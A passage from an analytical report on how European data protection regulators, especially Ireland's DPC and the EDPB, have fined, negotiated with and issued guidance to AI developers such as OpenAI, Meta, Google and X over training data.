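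That last worry may be overstated, because the EDPB's opinion provides for the lead authority to continue a transferred case. A gap would open only if Ireland refused the case or an Irish court stopped it. Developers still have a bad incentive, since a company under investigation in a dozen countries gains time by moving the cases to a thirteenth. The Garante could have avoided the problem by working faster. It had more than ten months between its suspension of ChatGPT and Ireland's recognition of OpenAI's office, but it opened formal proceedings only twenty days before that recognition.

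In March 2026 the Garante was not yet ready to say whether it would appeal, because the court had not published its reasons. The reasons became public in May. As of late November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ended with the annulment of 18 March and listed no appeal, although one could exist without appearing there.

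OpenAI would probably have set up its European headquarters in Dublin without pressure from regulators, as US technology companies have done for years for tax and other reasons. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the investigations of 2023 added to the pressure that led OpenAI and other AI companies to set up in Europe. But OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak and six days before the Italian suspension, so the suspension cannot have caused that step. It may have encouraged OpenAI to turn the newly registered company into an office that the DPC would recognize, which took another eleven months.

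### Why Ireland has collected so little

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for most of the large American platforms because so many of them have their European headquarters in Dublin. It had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by April 2026, according to its public list, *Fines*. In September it fined Google another €403 million. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the total at about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid.

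The April list shows where the rest stood:

| Status | Entries | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |
| Not yet confirmed by a court | 2 | €0.1 million |
| Under appeal | 12 | €4,018 million |

Meta's payment of a single €17 million fine from 2022 made up 85% of the money collected. Twitter paid €450,000. Most of the others who paid were Irish banks, councils and public agencies, whose fines averaged about €150,000. Organizations paid small fines but companies challenged large ones in court.

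Irish law encourages this because a fine does not become payable until a court confirms it. A company has 28 days to appeal, and it keeps the money while the appeal is pending. The DPC told The Irish Times that many of the fines depended on a WhatsApp case before the EU's Court of Justice (*Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026). If Meta earns an assumed 3% a year on the €1.2 billion that the DPC fined it in May 2023, each year of delay is worth €36 million, enough to cover substantial legal costs.

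Investigations are slow too, even before any appeal. The Google fine concerns the company's use of people's location data. The complaints dated from 2018 and the DPC opened its inquiry in 2020, but it did not reach a decision until September 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, calls the case another example of Ireland's enforcement problem. By then, Google had already changed several of its practices for handling user data, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The fine did not cause those changes, though the inquiry may have.

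Companies will still owe the unpaid fines if they lose their appeals, however, and the DPC said in January 2026 that it regarded none of the fines as uncollectable. The widely quoted claim that Ireland collects 0.6% of its fines is based on figures reported by The Journal (2024), which showed that €19.9 million of €3.26 billion had been paid by October 2024. The share has since dropped below 0.5%, mainly because the DPC kept issuing large fines, so the drop does not by itself show that enforcement has weakened.

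### How likely is a fine?

Only 1.3% of GDPR cases in Europe between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, which PPC Land (2026) attributes to EDPB data. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, totalling €47,000. These rates are poor estimates of p, the probability of a sanction, for OpenAI or Google. The cases include very many minor complaints, such as one about a shop that didn't answer a customer's request for their data, and a frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users attracts far more attention than the average Portuguese company.

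Judging by the Irish list, however, a fine seems quite likely once the DPC opens a large inquiry into a platform, though the list omits inquiries that ended without a fine. Meta and its subsidiaries account for nine entries and about €2.85 billion.

Neither number measures the risk of a fine for training a model. The DPC had not fined anyone for that by April 2026, and the one major Italian attempt to do so failed. A developer's lawyers might reasonably estimate the risk at 5% or 40%, because the available cases don't rule out either figure.

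### Amazon and Clearview AI

Large fines can also fail on appeal. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 for targeting advertisements without proper consent. In March 2026, within days of the OpenAI ruling, Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the fine. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault or whether the penalty was proportionate. The case went back to the regulator, which can impose a new fine.

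PPC Land (2026) calculates that 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines to date has been annulled or is under challenge. This isn't a failure rate, because it includes fines that courts have not yet ruled on. But the Amazon ruling does make large fines harder to impose, because the regulator has to prove fault and justify the amount as well as establish the violation.

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has no European office and little reason to pay GDPR fines. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France also ordered it to stop collecting images of people in France and delete those it had. When Clearview did not show that it had complied, France added €5.2 million in 2023. The Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintained that EU law did not apply to it. The Dutch regulator concluded that the earlier fines had not changed the company's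 conduct and began investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

In the United States, where Clearview has offices and customers, it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022 and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses. Clearview responded differently there mainly because an American court could enforce its orders against the company, which the European regulators could not do. The amount of money at stake explains little of the difference.

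### A late fine against an early suspension

The deterrence condition set out earlier, G > p × S / (1 + r)^t, helps to compare these fines with a suspension.

Take a €400 million fine, roughly the size of Google's. Google's case took eight years from the first complaints to the decision, and the appeal might take two more, so assume a delay of ten years. Assume also a one in four chance that the fine survives everything and a discount rate of 10%. The expected cost today is

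0.25 × €400 million / 1.1^10 ≈ €39 million

Now suppose that a regulator might instead suspend the service three months after the violation, also with a one in four chance, and that the developer earns €50 million a month in the countries affected. These figures are assumptions too. The suspension would deter as much as the fine if it cost the developer €158 million:

0.25 × €158 million / 1.1^0.25 ≈ €39 million

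That is a little over three months offline. For an impatient company with a discount rate of 30%, the expected cost of the fine drops to about €7 million, and a 19-day suspension would cost as much.

The example overstates the effect of suspensions in some ways. Not all lost revenue is lost profit, and regulators suspend services so rarely that a one-in-four chance is probably too high. But the example also omits the main advantage of suspensions, which is that the company can end the loss by complying. If compliance costs €5 million and every month offline costs €50 million, the company will comply within days. A company can't escape a fine for past conduct by complying, so its best response is usually to hire lawyers.

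The size of a sanction in euros seems to be a poor guide to its effect. The Italian suspension probably cost OpenAI much less in lost revenue (about $1.7 million, on the earlier guess) than the €15 million fine would have, but it got results within weeks.

### Do sanctions deter companies?

Research on companies in general offers only moderate support for fines. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson et al., 2014) combined studies of laws, punishments, inspections and other regulatory measures. Some of the studies tracked actual violations, while others asked managers what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Punishment on its own had no consistent deterrent effect. Combinations of measures reduced offending most clearly, as Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid would predict. These findings are a reason not to rely on fines alone, but the studies varied too much in quality and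 subject to show that fines don't work.

Fines can work very well under good conditions. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations statewide by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from mills learning that their regulator was willing to fine. Sanctions without a financial penalty had no detectable effect.

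Two differences between paper mills and AI developers matter here. Mills had to measure and report their own discharges every month, so a regulator could easily see a violation, while a GDPR regulator often needs years to establish what a company did with its data. Many similar mills could also learn from each other's punishment, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers.

Publicity may also deter violations without any payment. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied the US workplace safety regulator's practice of issuing press releases about penalties above a certain amount, comparing the effects of penalties just above and just below that cutoff. A press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 additional inspections would have. The effect is probably weaker for Google or OpenAI, whose disputes with regulators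 are already in the news every month.

There is less evidence about the GDPR itself. Ford and colleagues, in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (2022), studied 25 announcements of fines and found that the companies' shares fell within three days by about 1% on average, relative to what overall market movements would predict. In most cases the lost market value was much larger than the fine. If this finding held up, even a modest fine would be a serious threat, but the sample is small and a large company's shares can easily move by 1% for unrelated reasons. The study also did not measure whether the companies treated people's data any differently afterwards.

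*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, offers a better test of conduct. It tracked more than 27,000 websites and counted the outside technology companies, such as advertisers and analytics services, that each site connected to its pages. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the number fell by 15% for EU users. By the end of the year the overall number had recovered, but the drop persisted for advertising companies, which regulators were scrutinizing most.

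We would expect this pattern if websites feared enforcement, waited to see whether it came, and relaxed where it didn't. Other explanations are possible, such as some sites switching services off temporarily while they arranged consent forms. But the pattern fits the paper mills example fairly well. The threat of a fine changed conduct before anyone had paid one, and the change lasted where the threat still seemed real.

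None of these studies covers AI developers, but they suggest that several prompt, visible penalties would deter more effectively than a single enormous penalty many years later.

### What decisions achieve when nobody pays

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb, which has brought many of the complaints against large platforms, argues that Ireland's Data Protection Commission has "de facto not enforced the GDPR against US Big Tech", PPC Land reports. The group also objected in 2025 when Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as one of its three data protection commissioners.

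This charge rests on more than unpaid fines. Other authorities objected to the DPC's draft of its 2021 decision against WhatsApp, and the EDPB required it to impose a much higher fine than it had planned. In January 2025 the DPC lost a case in the EU's General Court over its refusal to investigate part of a complaint about Meta, which had been filed on the first day of the GDPR, almost seven years earlier. These episodes suggest that the DPC, as well as companies and courts, was responsible for some of the delay.

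A decision usually contains more than a fine. The DPC can also order a company to change a practice in the same decision. In December 2022, it fined Meta €390 million and rejected the company's claim that its contract with Facebook and Instagram users entitled it to show them targeted advertisements. The decision gave Meta three months to comply. The fine was still under appeal in April 2026, but Meta had switched to legitimate interests as its legal basis in April 2023. After the Court of Justice cast doubt on that basis too, and Norway's regulator imposed a temporary ban with daily fines, Meta began in November 2023 to ask European users to either consent or pay for a version without advertisements.

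That was a real change to a very profitable business, and Meta made it while the fine was still unpaid. The DPC deserves only part of the credit, because it had been inclined to accept Meta's contract argument until the EDPB overruled it on a complaint by noyb. Critics also dispute whether a choice between consent and a monthly fee is fair.

The decision also set a precedent. Four months later, the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, told OpenAI that it could not use a contract as its legal basis for training on users' chats and would have to choose consent or legitimate interests. The Garante might have reached that view anyway, but it could now rely on the earlier decision instead of making the full argument itself.

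Corrective orders can also have no practical effect. The May 2023 decision that fined Meta €1.2 billion also ordered it to suspend transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States. Before the deadline, the EU and the US agreed on a new legal framework for such transfers, so Meta could continue them.

Another argument for fines is that they make negotiation credible, but the DPC's bargaining strength more plausibly comes from its power to stop data processing, or to ask a court to stop it. Meta paused its European AI training in 2024 after talks with the DPC, and X gave up using some European posts to train its chatbot, Grok, after the DPC took it to court. The Cross-Border Data Forum treats these as real achievements, but distinguishes them from enforcement that clarifies the law for the rest of the market. By 2024, Meta had learned that the DPC was willing to fine it and to order changes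 that could cost more than the fines. But it had also learned that it could put off paying for years, which probably weakened the threat of another fine.

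## What has the Irish regulator obtained by negotiating with AI developers?

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises AI developers mostly by negotiating with them, usually before a product launches in Europe, and fines play a small part. Since 2023 its talks with companies have delayed Google's Bard chatbot, held up Meta's AI training for almost a year, and led several companies to drop plans to train models on private messages. When X refused to stop training its Grok models on European users' posts, the DPC went to court.

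### How supervision works

A developer with its European headquarters in Ireland often tells the DPC about a new product months before launch and sends it documents. The main one is a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before processing likely to pose a high risk to people. In it the company describes what it will do with the data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. DPC staff ask questions and send recommendations, and the company replies with changes. The DPC may also require a report, some months after launch, on how well the safeguards work.

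The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its negotiation with AI developers as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from its formal inquiries. A company can ignore a recommendation and launch. The DPC can then ask the Irish High Court to halt the data processing, or open an inquiry that may end in an order or a fine.

The talks are not entirely voluntary. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 352 engagements with multinational technology companies that year, and the DPC made the first approach in 57% of them. Across all sectors, the DPC had 1,222 engagements but issued only ten final decisions, one of which fined a technology company (TikTok). With 295 staff and a budget of €29 million, it could hardly run a formal inquiry into every new product.

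The results vary. In March 2025 LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it wanted to start training its own generative models on European members' data in early November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the kinds of data it would use and shortened the period they would come from. It also did more to exclude under-18s' data and added filters for sensitive material, such as trade union content, on certain pages and groups.

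LinkedIn had changed what went into its models, but OpenAI's talks with the DPC over ChatGPT Agent led to much smaller changes, mostly to what the company told users. The agent can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table for a user. OpenAI told the DPC about it in February 2025, and DPC staff reviewed the impact assessment and asked for a demonstration of the system's back end. OpenAI then rewrote a help page, linked to it when users first opened the agent, and added notices telling them to monitor what the agent did. It launched the agent in the EU in July.

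The DPC avoids certifying anything, which leaves it free to act later. It says that it "has not approved or found compliant" LinkedIn's training, but concluded that the new safeguards made further intervention unnecessary for the time being.

### What the figures for 180 products show

The September 2026 report covers about 180 AI products and services that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervised between 2021 and 2025. The products ranged from large language models to recommendation systems and age checks, and the companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). A deputy commissioner said that AI accounts for 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

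Most of the AI engagements ended in recommendations. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of the supervision function's "decisions" involved transparency. Supervision doesn't produce decisions in the legal sense, so the figure presumably refers to recommendations. The DPC claims that companies significantly improved their legal bases, transparency, and protection of children, and significantly reduced their use of data.

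These numbers are good evidence that the DPC sees many products early and finds something to correct in most of them, but weak evidence that products became much safer for users. A count of recommendations gives a clearer hyperlink the same weight as a smaller training set. Companies that expect the DPC to ask for changes may also include something in the first draft that they can easily give up. The DPC also has an interest in presenting its main way of working as a success. I trust its account of what companies changed more than its account of why, because a company could publicly contradict a false claim about its own product.

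A better test of supervision would compare the same product inside and outside Europe, or have someone other than the DPC check which recommendations companies were still following a year later. The disputes with Google, Meta and X are easier to judge because there is other evidence, such as postponed launches and court hearings.

### Google postpones Bard

Google told the DPC in May 2023 that it intended to launch Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, in the EU in June. The DPC sent a detailed list of questions, and Google paused the launch, according to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023). The problem was largely missing paperwork. Silicon Republic quotes deputy commissioner Graham Doyle as saying in mid-June that the DPC had received no detailed briefing and had not seen an impact assessment.

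Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July. By then it had given users more information about how it used their data and ways to opt out of some uses (Akin Gump, *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard*, 2023). It also agreed to review the product and report to the DPC after three months.

The DPC obtained a delay of about a month and some better notices and settings. Its influence may have started earlier, since Google had already left out the EU when it opened Bard to some 180 countries in May. Italy had suspended ChatGPT weeks before, so Google had good reason to expect objections from European regulators.

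The talks did not settle whether Google had built the underlying model lawfully. In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before it used Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, the model that powered Bard at its European launch. If an assessment was necessary, it was due before development began, so negotiating over the finished chatbot in the summer of 2023 could not make up for a missing one.

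### Meta's pause

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its large language model on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram. Users had until 26 June to object, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*. The DPC asked Meta to pause, and Meta agreed in mid-June, before it had started training on the data.

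The regulators' part in the pause is fairly clear, because Meta stopped at the DPC's request and only in Europe. Meta was also under pressure from the privacy group noyb, which had filed complaints in eleven countries a week earlier, and Hamburg's data protection commissioner supported the DPC.

The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for a common view on AI training, which the board gave in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Meta sent revised documents in February 2025 and resumed its plan on 27 May.

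| | Plan of 2024 | Plan of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Adults' public posts, photos and captions | Adults' public content, with updated filtering and de-identification |
| Legal basis | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
| People included | Everyone who did not object | Everyone who did not object |
| Time to object | Until 26 June 2024 | More than a year in total |
| Notices | Notifications in 2024 | Further notifications in 2025, a longer notice period, and instructions for making posts private |

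Meta also made the objection form easier to use and made sure it worked inside the apps and in every European country, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). It updated the filters on the model's output, too.

The Cross-Border Data Forum wrote that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. That seems to overstate the change. The source of the data, the legal basis and the reliance on people opting out all stayed the same. Under either plan, people who never opened the notification would have their data used for training. But the difference was large for people who wanted to refuse, because they got much more time and a form that worked. How much the pause achieved therefore depends mainly on how many people objected.

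The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia challenged the revised plan in Germany, asking the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction against the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025. After the limited examination that such proceedings allow, it accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because of the safeguards Meta had added. The judges noted that their view matched the DPC's. Hamburg's commissioner, who had been preparing separate urgent measures against Meta, then dropped them.

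The ruling shows that negotiating with a regulator can have the awkward side effect of giving a company valuable support in court. The DPC insists that it has not approved Meta's training, but the court was somewhat reassured that the DPC had looked at the plan and let it proceed.

The follow-up has also been less firm than the DPC first suggested. In May 2025 it required Meta to report on how well its safeguards worked, and *Meta's AI tool's better, but we're still watching it, says Irish watchdog* (Kroet, 2025) reported that this was due in October. The DPC's annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, no longer gives a date and describes Meta's report as due once the company has completed a training run with European data. This may be sensible, since Meta can't evaluate filters on a model it hasn't finished, but it also means the evaluation will arrive after the model has been trained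 on the data.

### Why does the DPC keep returning to X?

On 7 May 2024, X began using European users' public posts to train Grok, a family of models developed by the related company xAI. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), the DPC's lawyers told the High Court that X had refused the regulator's request to stop or to postpone the next version of Grok.

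In August the DPC applied to the High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it seek an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting processing when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. No lead authority had done this before, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X called the orders "draconian" and said it had complied with the GDPR throughout.

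At the hearing on 8 August, the judge agreed that the matter was urgent. In remarks published by the Data Protection Commission (2024), she noted that X had introduced its safeguards months after the processing began and had not offered them to all users at once. X agreed that day to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it gave the court a permanent undertaking to delete that data and not to process it again. X's lawyer said it had already deleted the data, and the judge struck out the case without deciding whether X had broken the law.

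The undertaking covered less than three months of processing, and its reported terms did not require X to delete or retrain any model. The judge had observed that X already seemed to be training Grok on the posts, and deleting posts does not remove what a model has learned from them.

The DPC has intervened at least three more times since then:

- In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok.
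- In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another, after media reports that people were using Grok on X to make sexualized images of real people, including children.
- In November 2026 it asked X to stop training models on information gathered by Grok Bot, X's AI agent, including information about people other than the user. X confirmed that it had suspended this, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a POLITICO report.

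There is no public evidence that X broke its 2024 undertaking. The inquiry into sexualized images concerns what Grok produces, which the court case did not cover. It also examines whether X assessed the risks and designed the feature with data protection in mind, which is closer to a product safety question than to a dispute over training data.

The April 2025 inquiry is different because it concerns a practice that the DPC had already gone to court over. The undertaking covered one batch of posts and left open whether X could lawfully train on the next. Grok Bot was a new product, but X again started training and stopped when the DPC objected. LinkedIn, by contrast, had given the DPC nearly eight months' notice.

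I think X kept its promise, but the promise was too narrow, because a commitment about one set of data is of little use once the company has collected more. The DPC could have pressed X to provide notice and an impact assessment before training on any new category of European data. That might have been harder to obtain, because X gave up very little by agreeing to delete old posts, whereas a duty to give notice would have slowed every later release.

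### A promise not to train on private messages

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced the broadest commitments it has obtained so far. Several companies had planned to train models on material that their AI agents and similar personalized tools would extract from users' email and direct messages. They have given "clear commitments" not to do this, according to the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). Some have also made commitments about health records and other specially protected data, and talks on that data continue.

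The concession goes further than Meta's because the companies agreed to stop a use of data rather than explain it better. One reason is that an opt-out could not have solved the problem. If Anna connects an agent to her email account, the agent can also read what Ben has written to her. Ben gets no notice of this, so he cannot object. The DPC considered that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, so there was little left to negotiate except when the companies would agree.

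Stopping a plan before training can achieve more than punishing the company afterwards, because the model never learns from the data. Companies find it easier to agree before they have paid for the training run or built a product on the model. Negotiation can also be faster. Meta paused about three months after it first told the DPC of its plans, while the Google location case took eight years to end in a fine.

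Postponing training, however, protects people only if something changes before it goes ahead, and Meta did eventually train on public posts. A regulator that intervenes early also has to judge a plan from documents, before anyone has seen the harm, and it may delay a useful product for no good reason. Neither worry is a strong reason to let a developer train on strangers' private emails, since few of those people would mind if the training never happened.

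The harder problem is knowing whether the companies will keep their word. The DPC has not named them, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* points out, or published the terms. X may be one of them, given the timing of the Grok Bot request. Several details would decide how much the commitments are worth:

- Do they cover summaries that an agent writes from private messages, or only the messages themselves?
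- Do they protect a European whose message sits in an American user's inbox?
- Do they expire, or can a company withdraw after giving notice?
- What happens to anything a company has already used?

An outsider who knew the answers would still struggle to check compliance, because developers don't let the public inspect their training data. The DPC can demand documents and visit offices, but it depends heavily on what companies tell it. Throughout a formal inquiry, TikTok assured the DPC that no European users' data was stored on servers in China. In April 2025, near the end of the inquiry, TikTok told the DPC that it had discovered some there. That inquiry lasted years, so incorrect information could also go undetected in a few weeks of informal talks.

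Publishing the names and main terms would help, because a company has more to lose by breaking a public promise, and its employees would know what to report. The DPC might reply that companies would be less candid in talks if they expected the details to be published. That is a fair reason to keep product plans confidential, but a weak one for withholding the promise.

### Is this soft law?

The DPC's recommendations do not bind anyone, and most of these cases ended without an order. The term "soft law" therefore fits OpenAI's help page reasonably well, but it doesn't fit X's agreement to suspend the processing. X refused the DPC's requests and agreed only on the day of the court hearing. It also gave its undertaking to the court, and a company that breaks such an undertaking risks being held in contempt.

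Google and Meta stopped without a lawsuit, but they knew the DPC could order them to. In Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*, DPC chair Des Hogan described its power as "quite broad" and warned that companies that neglect to study a product's effects risk having to change it.

These cases are therefore better evidence for Ayres and Braithwaite's view that persuasion works when companies believe the regulator will escalate than for what guidance can do on its own. X seems to have believed this less than Google or Meta did, possibly because no one had used section 134 before August 2024. The belief should be stronger now, and X did halt the Grok Bot training in November 2026 without another hearing.

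But the terms that the DPC obtains can be hard to enforce. A company that abandons a negotiated safeguard has not automatically broken the law. The DPC would have to show that processing data without that safeguard violates the GDPR, which means starting the formal case it had avoided.

### Private talks and public precedent

The cases of Meta and X illustrate the Cross-Border Data Forum's reservation that negotiated changes don't clarify the law for other companies. A developer that wants to know whether it may train on public posts can see that Meta was allowed to proceed and that X had to delete some data, but it can't find a reasoned decision from the DPC that explains the difference. X's mistake may have been to start before its safeguards were ready, or to refuse when asked.

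Private talks may also favor companies. The company provides most of the information and can afford to send lawyers and engineers to every meeting, while the people whose data is at stake do not take part. Because the talks end without a decision, unhappy users have no formal outcome to challenge in court. Smaller developers may also be at a disadvantage, since they learn less about what the DPC will accept than a company that meets it every month.

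The DPC mainly answers that prevention helps more people. It argues in its annual report that early contact lets it catch problems before any processing starts and use its staff where they can have the most effect. It can answer the complaint about precedent by pointing out that it asked for Opinion 28/2024 to get common criteria for all of Europe, and that it published its September 2026 report partly as guidance for other companies. It also says that it aims to treat all AI developers the same way, and that supervision does not stop it from opening an inquiry.

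The first part of this answer is persuasive, because LinkedIn's smaller training set and the year Meta's users were given to object would have been worth much less if they had come after the models were finished. The second part is weaker. Companies can still argue about how general criteria apply, and the DPC's account of its own talks is not a ruling that a court can review. The April 2025 inquiry into Grok could produce such a ruling, but it began almost a year after X started the training at issue in the court case, and the DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025.

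## Do guidance and findings without penalties change practice?

Since 2023 European data protection authorities have published far more guidance than decisions about AI training, and it is hard to find a large developer that changed its practices because of guidance alone. Findings against a named company seem to have more effect, even without a penalty. During a three-year Canadian investigation that ended without a fine or an order, OpenAI began masking personal data before training its models, though the investigation was only one of several possible reasons for the change.

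### The ChatGPT taskforce

The EDPB set up its taskforce so that the national authorities investigating ChatGPT could agree on how to read the law. They published their conclusions in the *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* in May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's launch.

The authorities' clearest criticism concerned accuracy. OpenAI's warnings made users less likely to misread ChatGPT's answers, but the authorities considered the warnings "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). They wanted developers to tell users explicitly that the text may be biased or made up. They also noted that OpenAI steered people who wanted a correction towards erasure, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. They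 did not accept that technical impossibility excused breaking the GDPR, but they didn't explain how a developer should correct a false statement inside a model.

These views were preliminary, and they left each authority free to reach its own conclusion (PONT Data&Privacy, *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024)). The taskforce may even have slowed enforcement. Global Relay mentions reports that several national authorities were waiting for it to finish before they acted. By the time the taskforce published its report, OpenAI had a recognized Irish office and the national cases were moving to the Irish regulator.

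### When is a model anonymous?

The EDPB issued *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) in response to the DPC's request for a common position on AI training. The Opinion covers when a model counts as anonymous, whether legitimate interests can justify training, and what happens if a developer trained a model unlawfully.

Whether a model is anonymous matters because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, nobody can demand that the developer erase their data from it. The EDPB decided that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To qualify, the likelihood of identifying people through it must be "insignificant", as Euronews (2024) reports. Authorities have to consider both deliberate attacks, such as attempts to reconstruct the training data, and accidental leaks in answers to ordinary questions, according to PSC Europe's *Processing personal data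 in AI models*. If a persistent user can get a chatbot to print a private person's phone number from its training data, the model probably isn't anonymous.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken almost the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that large language models store no personal data. The commissioner concluded that people therefore have no rights over the model itself, and that training a model unlawfully does not make it unlawful to use. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026), a study of text retrieval, reproduces the discussion paper in an appendix.

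The EDPB's approach fits the technical evidence better than Hamburg's. PPC Land (2026) cites research from the University of Tübingen in which language models memorized between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. Even 0.1% would be an enormous amount of text for a model trained on trillions of words, though most of it may not be about anyone in particular. However, the EDPB's test is much harder to apply, because a developer can't try every possible attack and "insignificant" has no numerical threshold. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted further guidelines on anonymization, partly to take account of a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026)).

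### A cycling forum and the three-step test

A developer can rely on legitimate interests only if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, apply these conditions to web data in more detail.

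Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot on fifteen years of posts from an open forum for amateur cyclists.

1. **Interest.** The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB accepts that building a conversational assistant can qualify, so the developer should pass easily. If it doesn't yet know what the model will be used for, it should at least state whether the aim is commercial or scientific.
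2. **Necessity.** The posts must help to build the chatbot, and there must be no equally effective but less intrusive way of doing it. The developer can argue that it needs to see how people discuss gears and punctures. It can hardly argue that it needs their email addresses or the home addresses where they meet for rides, so it should filter those out.
3. **Balance.** Members of a forum that anyone can read, and that warns them about scraping, can reasonably expect it. If the forum blocks automated visitors and bans AI training, they can't. The developer also has to consider how sensitive the posts are, whether some members are children, and the fact that it can't easily remove their data once the model is trained.

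If the third step goes against the developer, the developer can add safeguards and repeat the step. It might let members object before it collects anything, replace names with placeholders, or remove duplicate posts to make memorization less likely. The safeguards have to go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so publishing a privacy notice doesn't count.

Posts about a member's epilepsy raise a separate problem, because the GDPR generally prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies. Drawing on a court ruling about search engines, the EDPB says that a developer that tried to exclude such posts but collected a few by accident may be able to continue if it deletes them as soon as it finds them and stops the model from revealing them.

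Two of the EDPB's examples show the range of outcomes. A company fails if it collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no precautions against misuse. A company building a text model generally passes if it uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits memorization, lists its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights.

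Read strictly, the second example excludes much of the ordinary web. If a local newspaper reports a cyclist's crash, for instance, the cyclist did not make that information public. Most large training sets fall somewhere between the two cases, as does the cycling forum. Two competent lawyers could apply the test to the forum and disagree, and the developer's own lawyer makes the first decision.

### What if the developer trained the model unlawfully?

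National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data* (2024) covers the EDPB's answers to the DPC's questions. On unlawful training, the EDPB distinguished three situations:

- If the developer itself uses a model that still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case whether the original violation makes the later use unlawful.
- If another company uses such a model, it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, for instance by finding out whether a regulator or court has ruled against the developer.
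- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the original violation should not affect later use, provided that this use involves no personal data.

A&O Shearman notes that the authorities keep their usual powers in all three situations. The EDPB also mentioned deleting the model itself as a possibility, where that would be proportionate and a smaller step would not work.

The duty on other companies could be the most effective part. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data protection and training AI models* (2024) put it in its headline. A bank that wants to build a service on someone else's model has a reason to ask how the developer got its data, and it can choose another developer if it dislikes the answer. That would put commercial pressure on developers without any regulator opening a case. But the check has little effect when regulators rarely issue decisions. After the Court of Rome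 annulled the OpenAI decision in March 2026, there was no final European decision on ChatGPT's launch for a bank to consult.

### Where 19 sets of guidance disagree

Regulators outside the EU have published guidance too. In a March 2026 article that PPC Land describes in detail, Wenlong Li, Yueming Zhang, Qingqing Zheng and Aolan Li compared 19 guidelines from 2020 to 2024, along with regulators' interventions against AI companies. All 19 guidelines recognized legitimate interests as a relevant legal basis, but they agreed less on more practical questions.

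| Question | What the authorities said |
|---|---|
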